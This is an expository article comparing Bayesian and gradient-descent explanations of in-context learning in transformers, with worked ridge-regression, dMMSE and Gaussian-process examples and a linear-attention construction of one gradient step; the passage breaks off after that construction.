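# Bayesian and optimization-based explanations of in-context learning, and how they fit together

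## Two explanations of learning from a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve its predictions by using examples or other information in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs French words with English ones: maison → house, chat → cat, chien →. A large language model continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Researchers first widely noticed the ability in GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. It surprised them because GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text.

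The task is the hidden rule that generates a prompt, here French-to-English translation. There are two well-known explanations of how a network performs a task when given only a few examples of it. In the Bayesian explanation, the network infers the task from the examples, using expectations formed in pretraining. In the optimization-based explanation, the network's layers run a learning algorithm on the examples, much like fitting a line to data points.

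### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes its input as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, one layer after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ receives a weighted sum over the tokens up to and including its own,

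$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V h_j .$$

Here $V$ is a learned matrix. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well a "query" vector computed at position $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at position $j$. Real layers run several such sums in parallel and rescale the results. The other part, the feedforward block, applies one small nonlinear network to every position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final vector.

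A forward pass is one run from the first layer to the last, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so depth limits how many steps the network can do in sequence, which matters if it is supposed to be running a step-by-step procedure. After training, $V$ and all the other matrices stay fixed. Only the vectors differ from prompt to prompt, so whatever the network learns from the examples in a prompt must be stored in the vectors.

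### Inferring the task

Suppose the prompt is 2 → 4, 3 → ?, and only two rules ever occur, doubling and squaring. The prior is the probability of each rule before any examples, say 0.8 for doubling and 0.2 for squaring. The likelihood of a rule is the probability it gives to the examples in the prompt. Both rules turn 2 into 4, so their likelihoods are equal, and the posterior (the prior reweighted by the likelihood) stays at 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior prediction averages the rules' predictions using these weights, so 6 has a probability of 0.8 and 9 has a probability of 0.2. Another example, 3 → 9, would reduce the likelihood of doubling to zero and leave squaring as the only candidate.

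In symbols, let $P(f)$ be the prior probability of a task $f$, and let $L(f) = f(y_1 \mid x_1) \cdots f(y_k \mid x_k)$ be its likelihood, the product of the probabilities that it gives to the $k$ examples. With $g$ running over all possible tasks, the posterior probability of $f$ is its share of the total,

$$\frac{P(f)\,L(f)}{\sum_{g} P(g)\,L(g)},$$

and the posterior prediction for a new input is the average of $f(y \mid x_{k+1})$ over that posterior. The Bayes predictor is the prediction that minimizes expected loss under a stated prior. If the loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, the Bayes predictor is the whole posterior prediction. If the model has to name a single number and the loss is the squared distance from the truth, it is the posterior mean. In the example that is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6,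 which neither rule would ever produce.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models come to do this simply by learning to predict text. (In the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) they get the credit for the first Bayesian reading of the phenomenon.) Their example is a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was"; GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Their account starts from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts its next word does better if it works out early what sort of document it is in. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of the document a latent concept. Faced with a prompt, the model does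 the same thing:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The main difficulty for the theory is that a prompt is improbable text even under the right concept, because a biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues handled this by taking the ratio of the prompt's probability under each wrong concept to its probability under the right one. Each example lowers this ratio, and each unnatural join between examples can raise it by a bounded amount. If the examples lower the ratio more than the joins raise it, the ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the wrong concepts' contributions to the integral vanish. The model's prediction then becomes as accurate as possible. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its pretraining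 distribution exactly, that a hidden Markov model (a chain of unobserved states that emit tokens) generates each document, and that the prompt's concept is among those in the pretraining family.

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset, GINC, with five concepts and about ten million tokens. In-context accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When they pretrained on a single concept, so that there was nothing to infer, extra examples no longer helped. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts outside the pretraining family. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, did better than transformers. On the version of GINC with the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the largest transformer 84.7%. So the explanation is about the pretraining data,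 and it should apply to any architecture that fits them well. It doesn't describe what happens inside the network, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting learning as a result of inference "without an explicit inference algorithm".

### Fitting a rule to the examples

The other explanation grew out of a simpler kind of task, linear regression. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and each output $y = w^\top x$ is a weighted sum of them, sometimes with random noise added. The weight vector $w$ defines the task and is separate from the network's own weights.

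Least squares picks the $w$ that makes the sum of squared errors on the examples as small as possible. The method is old: Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, trace its first publication to Legendre and its later justification to Gauss. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the size of the weights, and its answer has a closed formula,

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

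where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ collects the outputs. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares back. (With fewer examples than dimensions many vectors fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest.) Gradient descent reaches an answer by repeated small corrections instead. It starts from some $w$, often zero, and applies

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

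again and again, with $\eta$ as the step size and $N$ as the number of examples. Take one dimension and the single example 2 → 4. Least squares gives $w = 2$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.6. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 goes from 0 to 0.8, then 1.28, then about 1.57, and creeps up towards 2. If it stops early it falls short of the least-squares answer, as ridge regression does.

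Garg and colleagues made regression the standard test bed for in-context learning. For each training prompt, they drew a new weight vector and a set of inputs from a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, computed the outputs, and arranged the inputs and outputs as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, with each $x$ and each $y$ taking the place of a token. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch, without any text, to predict each $y$ from everything before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, for a total of 32 million weight vectors. They then froze the network and tested it on new weight vectors.

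The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. Least squares has zero error after 20 examples, because 20 noise-free examples determine the 20 unknowns. Averaging the nearest examples did far worse than either method.

Garg and colleagues tested whether the network could be relying on stored weight vectors from training. They computed that even the best match among all 32 million would leave an error of around 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and its error came close to that of the original network. They concluded that the network encodes an algorithm for linear regression. The comparison rules out looking up the closest stored vector, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The network also didn't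 fully match exact least squares. When they tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas exact least squares would still have had zero error.

Another of their experiments fits both explanations equally well. They trained a network on weight vectors in which only three of the 20 entries were nonzero. It beat least squares and roughly tied with Lasso, a regression method that favors zeros (0.09 against 0.08 after ten examples). The Bayesian explanation is that the network has learned a prior that most entries are zero and predicts accordingly. The optimization-based explanation is that it runs an iterative algorithm, like those ordinary software uses to solve Lasso, which has no closed formula.

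In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) turned the algorithmic reading into a hypothesis about mechanism. They wrote that earlier work had characterized what functions a network can learn in context, and they wanted to know how it learns them. They proposed that the network holds a small model of the task, such as an estimate of $w$, in its internal vectors and updates that model as examples come in. They supported this by proving that suitable transformer weights exist and by comparing trained networks with textbook methods.

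von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, working in parallel, committed themselves to one algorithm. Their hypothesis is that the forward pass builds a loss function out of the examples in the prompt and reduces it by gradient-based optimization, and they showed that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one such step. They connected this to "mesa-optimization", the name that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 to an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. They were also modest about its reach, and expected results on stripped-down transformers to explain only a limited part of in-context learning elsewhere.

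### Why they looked like rivals

Part of the disagreement was about the word "learning". Xie and colleagues put "learns" in quotation marks when describing what a language model does with a prompt. *Learning without training* (2025) presents their position as the view that examples serve only as Bayesian conditioning "rather than true learning", and contrasts it with work that treats the forward pass as implicit gradient descent. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes the Bayesian process as "locating" concepts the model already has. A model that only locates known tasks should fail on a task it has never seen, while a model that runs a learning algorithm should succeed. Garg and colleagues opened their paper by asking whether language models learn new tasks from examples or pick from tasks they already know.

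The early experiments used set-ups that are not comparable, although their results seemed to divide along the same line. The GINC networks failed on unseen concepts, which lay outside the prior because GINC had only five concepts. The regression networks succeeded on unseen weight vectors, which were new draws from a Gaussian. A Gaussian prior allows for such draws, so this success is not evidence against Bayesian inference.

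The network trained on 10,000 weight vectors is a harder case because there are two possible priors. The training-task prior is the distribution over the finite set of tasks used in pretraining, here the 10,000 vectors. The true-task prior is the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn, here the Gaussian. A Bayes predictor under the training-task prior could only return one of the 10,000 vectors or a blend of them weighted by how well each fits the prompt. The network's low error on new vectors looks much more like inference under the Gaussian, even though it was trained only on that sample. The claim that the network does Bayesian inference is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prior.

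Recent authors still treat the two explanations as alternatives. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, lists Bayesian inference and emulation of gradient descent as the two main theoretical perspectives, then pursues the latter. *When Context Sticks* (2026) presents the same pair and treats the transformer as a learned optimizer.

The training objective gives a good reason to doubt that the two explanations conflict. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, point out that a model with unlimited data and compute would minimize its loss by learning its pretraining distribution, which would make it a Bayes predictor. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, prove a similar result for transformers that they pretrain on simulated datasets to estimate statistical quantities. The output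 that minimizes the loss is the posterior mean and covariance. The argument doesn't depend on attention or layers, so it would also hold for an LSTM or an impossibly large lookup table. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, accordingly calls the gradient-descent interpretation complementary to the Bayesian one.

Still, the argument is about an ideal minimizer. A real network has a fixed depth and a finite training set, and it may fall well short of the ideal or settle on something else. The argument therefore doesn't settle how the two explanations are related. They may be equivalent, at least when a familiar algorithm computes exactly the best prediction under the prior. They may be competing claims that predict different outputs. Or they may answer different questions, one about which prediction is best given a prior and the other about the steps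 that lead to a prediction. Where the two explanations predict different outputs for a prompt, researchers can check which one the network's output is closer to. If the predictions match on every prompt, the evidence to distinguish them has to come from the vectors inside the network.

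## Mathematical results: when Bayesian inference and ridge regression give the same prediction

The two explanations predict identical outputs in one well-known case, when the weight vectors of the regression tasks are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the noise is also Gaussian. The Bayes predictor is then exactly ridge regression for every prompt. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Each of its assumptions can fail, and when one does, the predictions usually differ.

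### Why squared error leads to the posterior mean

Suppose a network has to answer a prompt with a single number $m$. Several tasks could have produced the examples in the prompt, and they disagree about the true value $f(x)$ at the new input. Write $\bar f$ for the posterior mean, the average of $f(x)$ over those tasks with their posterior probabilities as weights. The expected squared error on this prompt then splits in two:

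$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m)^2 \mid \text{prompt}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\bar f)^2 \mid \text{prompt}\big] + (\bar f - m)^2 .$$

To check this, write $f(x)-m$ as $(f(x)-\bar f) + (\bar f - m)$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because $f(x)-\bar f$ averages to zero. The network controls only $(\bar f - m)^2$, which is zero when $m = \bar f$. Training averages the error over many prompts, so a network whose output can vary freely from prompt to prompt would do best by giving the posterior mean every time. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training targets doesn't change this, because it adds $\sigma^2$ to the error whatever the network does. The frequency of each task in the training data acts as the prior, so nobody has to supply one.

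Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, average this split over prompts with $k = 1, \ldots, p$ examples and obtain an identity for the whole in-context risk, the expected squared error of a predictor $M$:

$$R(M) = \underbrace{\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P^k) - M_{\text{Bayes}}(P^k))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x_{k+1}) \mid D^k)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

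Here $D^k$ is the set of $k$ examples and $P^k$ is the prompt made of those examples and a new input. The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's output and the posterior mean, and better training can shrink it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the examples, and only more examples can reduce it. The identity holds for every architecture.

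In the noise-free regression experiments of Garg and colleagues, 40 examples determine the 20 unknown weights exactly. The posterior variance is then zero, so any error the network still makes is Bayes gap.

The size of the gap depends on the prior, though. A network trained on a limited set of tasks can have a small gap under the true-task prior and a large one under the training-task prior, or the reverse.

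### A bound on the Bayes gap

The identity doesn't guarantee that a real network's predictions are close to the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a guarantee for a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. A feedforward network turns each example $(x_i, y_i)$ into $m$ features, attention averages the features over the examples, and a second feedforward network computes a prediction from the average and the new input.

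Equal weights are less limiting than they seem when the examples are independent draws from one task. The order of the examples then carries no information, and Wakayama and Suzuki show that averaging any predictor over all orderings never increases its risk.

With $N$ pretraining prompts of $p$ examples each and inputs of dimension $d$, their bound on the expected gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

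$$m^{-2\alpha/(d+1)} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac1N .$$

The exponent $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the posterior mean responds to small changes in the examples. The first term is the cost of squeezing the examples into $m$ features. The other two are the cost of finite pretraining. A larger $m$ lowers one cost and raises another, and the best compromise gives

$$(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)} + \frac1N .$$

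For $d = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first exponent is $-1/4$, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. For the 20-dimensional inputs of Garg and colleagues, it would take about 2,900 times as much. These upper limits apply to any sufficiently smooth family of tasks. A network that exploits the linearity of a regression task could do far better.

The bound needs several assumptions:

- The task functions and the inputs are bounded.
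- The examples are independent once the task is fixed.
- Moving one of $k$ examples slightly shifts the posterior mean by an amount that shrinks like $1/k$.
- The network is the exact minimizer of the training loss, so the bound is silent on whether gradient training would find it.

Gaussian weights and inputs violate the boundedness assumption unless one truncates their distributions. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention, because its weights depend on the prompt. Uniform attention averages the examples without recording how many there were, but the posterior mean depends on that number, since ten examples justify more confidence than one. The bound is therefore easiest to trust for prompts of a single fixed length.

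Wakayama and Suzuki also trained GPT-2-style networks with ordinary attention and measured the Bayes gap directly on tasks where the posterior mean can be computed exactly. The gap generally fell as either $N$ or $p$ grew. A formula containing both quantities accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap. Formulas with $N$ alone or $p$ alone accounted for 3% and 2%, but they were unlikely to fit well because both quantities varied in the pooled measurements. The result supports the joint dependence on $N$ and $p$, but they don't treat it as evidence for the exact exponents.

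### Gaussian tasks: the posterior mean is ridge regression

So far the posterior mean could be any function of the prompt. To get ridge regression, assume that the weight vector has a Gaussian prior, $w \sim N(0, \tau^2 I)$, and that each output is $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$ with independent noise $\varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, and both are exponentials of squares:

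$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

Taking the factor $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ out of both exponents leaves

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2\Big]\Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The bracket is the quantity that ridge regression minimizes, with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Now let $A = X^\top X + \lambda I$ and $\hat w = A^{-1}X^\top y$, which is the ridge formula. Completing the square turns the bracket into

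$$(w - \hat w)^\top A\,(w - \hat w) + \text{terms without } w .$$

The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\sigma^2 A^{-1}$. A prediction $w^\top x$ is linear in $w$, so its posterior mean is $\hat w^\top x$, which is the ridge prediction.

The penalty controls how much the prediction relies on the examples. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a network trained on many such tasks can learn how much to rely on the examples as well as how to fit them. Noisier examples require a larger penalty, which pulls the weights more strongly towards zero, and a wider prior requires a smaller one. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and the formula gives the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. This is why least squares was the Bayes predictor in Garg and colleagues' noise-free experiments.

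The same predictor can look different across papers because they write the penalty in different ways. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses $\sigma^2$ because its prior variance is 1. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses $d\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts the examples in one prompt, because its prior variance is $1/d$ and it averages the squared errors instead of summing them.

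The two explanations agree here because the posterior is Gaussian, and a Gaussian's mode is also its mean. Ridge regression finds the posterior mode, the most probable weight vector, while squared-error training favors the posterior mean. For other priors, a penalized fit still gives the mode, with a penalty that depends on the prior, but the mean is generally different. A network could then solve the penalized problem exactly and still not be the Bayes predictor.

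### A finite list of tasks

A pretraining set contains finitely many tasks, and the training-task prior is spread over just those. Suppose it consists of $M$ equally frequent weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$. The same Bayes' rule now gives a sum in place of an integral:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y - Xw^{(i)}\|^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y - Xw^{(l)}\|^2\big)}\; w^{(i)} .$$

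The memorizing predictor for linear regression is the Bayes predictor under the training-task prior. Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The generalizing predictor is the Bayes predictor under the true-task prior, which is ridge regression when that prior is Gaussian.

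A small example shows how Bayesian inference and ridge regression can give different predictions. Suppose each input is a single number, so the task is one unknown weight $w$, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.5) with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Then $X^\top X = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $X^\top y = 1 + 3 = 4$.

Least squares gives $4/5 = 0.8$. Under an $N(0,1)$ prior the penalty is 0.25, and the posterior mean is $4/5.25 \approx 0.762$.

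Now suppose only three tasks occurred in pretraining, $w = -1$, $w = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, equally often. Their summed squared errors on the two examples are 16.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Since $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the unnormalized weights are $e^{-32.5}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-0.5}$. After normalization, $w = -1$ has practically no weight, $w = 0.5$ has weight 0.378 and $w = 1$ has weight 0.622. The posterior mean is $0.378 \times 0.5 + 0.622 \times 1 \approx 0.811$.

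Both 0.762 and 0.811 are exact Bayesian answers to the same data. No ridge penalty can produce 0.811, because a penalty only pulls the estimate from 0.8 towards zero. The most probable task is $w = 1$, so the mode and the mean also differ in this case.

With more data, the two predictions move further apart. If the prompt contained ten copies of each example, ridge regression would give 0.796 and dMMSE would give 0.997. The data point to a weight near 0.8. Ridge regression approaches that value because its Gaussian prior allows it and has less influence as examples accumulate. dMMSE considers only the three training tasks, so it gives that value zero probability, which no evidence can raise, and its prediction approaches the nearest training task instead. This is why prompts from new tasks are very useful for telling the two predictors apart. With no examples, ridge regression gives zero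 and dMMSE gives the average of the training tasks, about 0.167 here.

Some Bayes predictors fall between these two. Raventós and colleagues replace each training task with a narrow Gaussian around it, which allows for tasks near the ones in the list. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the posterior mean given the two examples above is 0.791. The estimate approaches dMMSE as the Gaussians narrow and least squares as they grow very wide.

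If the $M$ training tasks are themselves drawn from the Gaussian, dMMSE also approaches ridge regression as $M$ grows, because the tasks cover the distribution more densely. This takes far more tasks in high dimensions, where most new weight vectors have no close neighbor even in a long list of tasks. A trained network can therefore end up near dMMSE or near ridge regression, depending on the number of training tasks.

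### Sparse weights and unknown noise

Even with an unlimited supply of tasks, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression only if the prior over true tasks has the right form. Sparse tasks are a familiar exception. They are often modeled with a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|w|/b}$ in each coordinate and has a sharp peak at zero. Under this prior, the Lasso solution is the posterior mode but not the posterior mean.

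For the single example (1, 0.2), with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $b = 1$, Lasso minimizes $(0.2 - w)^2 + 0.5|w|$ and returns exactly 0. The posterior mean is about 0.14, because weights on both sides of zero remain plausible but positive ones fit the example better. A network trained on squared error over such tasks should output about 0.14, although people usually associate Lasso with sparse regression. Raventós and colleagues had no simple formula for the posterior mean when they studied Laplace tasks in eight dimensions, so they used a network trained on an endless stream of new Laplace tasks as a stand-in.

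The posterior mean is even harder to compute when the prior makes some weights exactly zero. Suppose that three of 20 weights are nonzero, with Gaussian values, and that the outputs are noisy. If we knew which three, the posterior mean would be the ridge regression solution on those three inputs. Since we don't, it is an average of the ridge solutions for all 1,140 possible choices, each weighted by the probability of that choice given the examples.

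Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer can approximate Lasso closely enough that, on sparse tasks, its error falls at the best possible rate as examples accumulate, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently sparse weight vector. Because it concerns only the rate, the Bayes predictor could still have lower error on a short prompt when the prior is known.

Ridge regression also stops being the Bayes predictor when the weights are Gaussian but the noise level is unknown. Each noise level calls for its own penalty, and the posterior mean averages the resulting ridge regressions, weighted by how probable each noise level is in view of the examples. To see what this does, let the noise variance be 0.01 or 1 with equal probability, keep the $N(0,1)$ prior, and compare two prompts:

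- (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.5), as before;
- (1, 0.8) and (2, 1.6).

Both prompts have $X^\top X = 5$ and $X^\top y = 4$, so ridge regression with any fixed penalty gives the same answer for each. The Bayes predictor gives different answers because the points in the second prompt lie exactly on a line through the origin, which makes low noise more likely. The probability of low noise is 0.47 for the first prompt and 0.91 for the second, and the posterior mean is 0.728 for the first and 0.787 for the second.

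Bai and colleagues gave an early account of how a transformer could cope with this, which they called in-context algorithm selection. They proved that there are transformer weights that carry out the following procedure:

1. Split the examples in the prompt into two groups.
2. Fit one ridge regression for each of $K$ candidate noise levels on one group.
3. Measure the error of each fit on the other group.
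4. Output a blend of the fits whose error is nearly the lowest.

The number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of examples $N$, and the number of parallel attention sums per layer is proportional to $K$. For large $N$ and $d$, the expected loss exceeds that of the Bayes predictor by at most an amount of order $(\log K / N)^{1/3}$. (Their transformer uses a simpler function than softmax in its attention.)

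The procedure is validation on held-out data and never computes a posterior probability, yet its predictions approach those of the Bayes predictor as the prompt grows. Nearly Bayesian outputs are therefore not evidence that a network weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

Bai and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on a mixture of two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 examples in the prompt, a single network came close to the lowest possible error at both levels, which no ridge regression with one fixed penalty did. Networks trained on only one level did well at that level and worse at the other. Comparing errors can't show whether the network selects one penalty, averages over two, or does something else.

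### Mixtures of task families

The same reasoning covers prompts that come from different kinds of task, say linear functions in some prompts and curved ones in others. Wakayama and Suzuki write the Bayes predictor for $T$ families as

$$M_{\text{Bayes}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \pi_i(D^k)\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{k+1}) \mid D^k, \text{family } i\big], \qquad \pi_i(D^k) \propto \alpha_i\, m_i(D^k).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of family $i$ in pretraining, and $m_i(D^k)$ is the probability of the observed outputs under that family, averaged over all its tasks. Each family contributes its own best prediction, so when a short prompt fits several families, the best answer is a mix of their predictions. Zhao stresses that no algorithm could identify the family with certainty from such a prompt.

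The Bayesian prediction usually mixes several families only briefly. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the probability of the wrong families falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example favors the true family on average and misleading examples are not too extreme. Once that probability is small, the prediction is close to the one for the true family alone. If that family has Gaussian weights and known noise, its prediction is the same as ridge regression on its features.

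They tested a mixture of three families, which applied a linear map to the inputs, their hyperbolic tangents, or their signed squares $x|x|$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the wrong families had a combined probability of 0.067 after three examples and 0.001 after five. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Examples in the prompt | Trained network | Bayes predictor for the mixture | Bayes predictor told the true family |
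|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

By the risk identity, the difference between the network's error and the mixture predictor's error is an estimate of the Bayes gap. This gap shrinks from about 1.1 to about 0.05, but as a share of the Bayes predictor's error it grows from 6% after one example to 43% after five. Wakayama and Suzuki describe the network as tracking the Bayes predictor, which is fair for the overall shape of the curve but is a weaker claim than saying that the network computes the posterior mean. Even the exact mixture predictor has about eight times the error of the predictor that knows the family, so a very small probability on the wrong family can still add a lot of error when the families make very different predictions.

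### Gaussian processes and predictive variance

Bayesian inference and penalized fitting can also agree when the functions are curves rather than straight lines. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values $f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_k)$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With the common Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2v^2)$, the functions are smooth and have similar values at nearby inputs.

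Because the noisy outputs $y$ and the unknown value $f(x)$ are jointly Gaussian, the standard formula for a conditional mean gives the posterior mean at once:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid X, y] = k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of example inputs, and the vector $k_x$ holds those between the examples and the new input. Kernel ridge regression fits a function to the examples, with a penalty on the function's roughness as measured by the kernel. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) write the solution as a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each example, with coefficients $c$ that solve $(K + \lambda I)c = y$. If $\lambda = \sigma^2$, the prediction equals the posterior mean of the Gaussian process.

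Ordinary ridge regression is the special case $\kappa(x, x') = \tau^2 x^\top x'$. For the examples (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.5), with $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the coefficients are about 0.952 and −0.095. At the input $x = 1$, the kernel values are 1 and 2, so the prediction is $0.952 - 2 \times 0.095 \approx 0.762$. This matches the earlier calculation, which solved for one weight per input dimension instead of one coefficient per example. A network whose output matches ridge regression could therefore be computing either of these quantities, or neither.

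The two predictions also match only if ridge regression uses the right kernel. If pretraining mixes functions from several kernels, such as smooth and wiggly curves, the posterior mean is a weighted average of kernel ridge regressions, as it is when the noise level is unknown.

Ridge regression, with or without a kernel, produces a mean and nothing else. The Bayesian calculation also gives the variance of the next output,

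$$\kappa(x,x) + \sigma^2 - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x ,$$

and Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct a transformer that approximates this variance along with the mean. It matters because language models train on the logarithmic loss, for which the Bayes predictor is the whole predictive distribution.

The two-example prompt shows that predictions with similar means can have differently shaped distributions. At the input $x = 3$, the Gaussian prior gives a single bell curve with mean 2.29 and variance 0.68. The list of three tasks gives a mean of 2.43, but its distribution has a tall peak near 3 and a lower one near 1.5. The dip between them is shallow because the noise blurs the peaks together. Without the noise, the output would almost certainly be either 1.5 or 3, and could not be 2.43.

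## Mathematical results: gradient descent in a transformer as a route to the posterior mean

For Gaussian regression tasks, the posterior mean is the ridge formula, $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. The matrix inverse is awkward for a transformer because an attention layer multiplies vectors and adds the results but doesn't invert matrices. Gradient descent approaches the same answer step by step using only multiplication and addition, so a stack of layers that each perform one step could get close to the posterior mean.

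### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who built on a 2021 result by Schlag and colleagues about attention without softmax. Softmax makes ordinary attention weights positive and sum to one. Without it, the weight between two positions is the dot product of a query and a key, and the layer is called a linear attention layer.

Each example gets one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, with the input in one part and the output in a separate slot. The new input $x$ gets the token $(x, -w_0^\top x)$, where $w_0$ is the weight vector from which gradient descent starts. The layer's matrices then do the following:

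- The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the output, so the attention weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$.
- The value matrix turns an example's token into $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$, the error of the starting weights on that example, and puts it in the output slot.
- A last matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$, the step size divided by the number of examples.

The layer sums over the examples and adds the total to the output slot of every token $j$:

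$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; -\Delta w^\top x_j, \qquad \Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Here $\Delta w$ is exactly one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. The value in the new input's slot changes from $-w_0^\top x$ to $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x$, and flipping its sign gives the prediction after one step.

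The two examples from the last section are (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.5). With $w_0 = 0$, $\eta/N = 0.1$ and a new input of 3, the attention weights are 3 and 6, and the values are −1.0 and −1.5. Their weighted sum is −12, so the slot becomes −1.2 and the prediction is 1.2. One step of gradient descent from zero moves the weight to 0.4, which gives the same prediction, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

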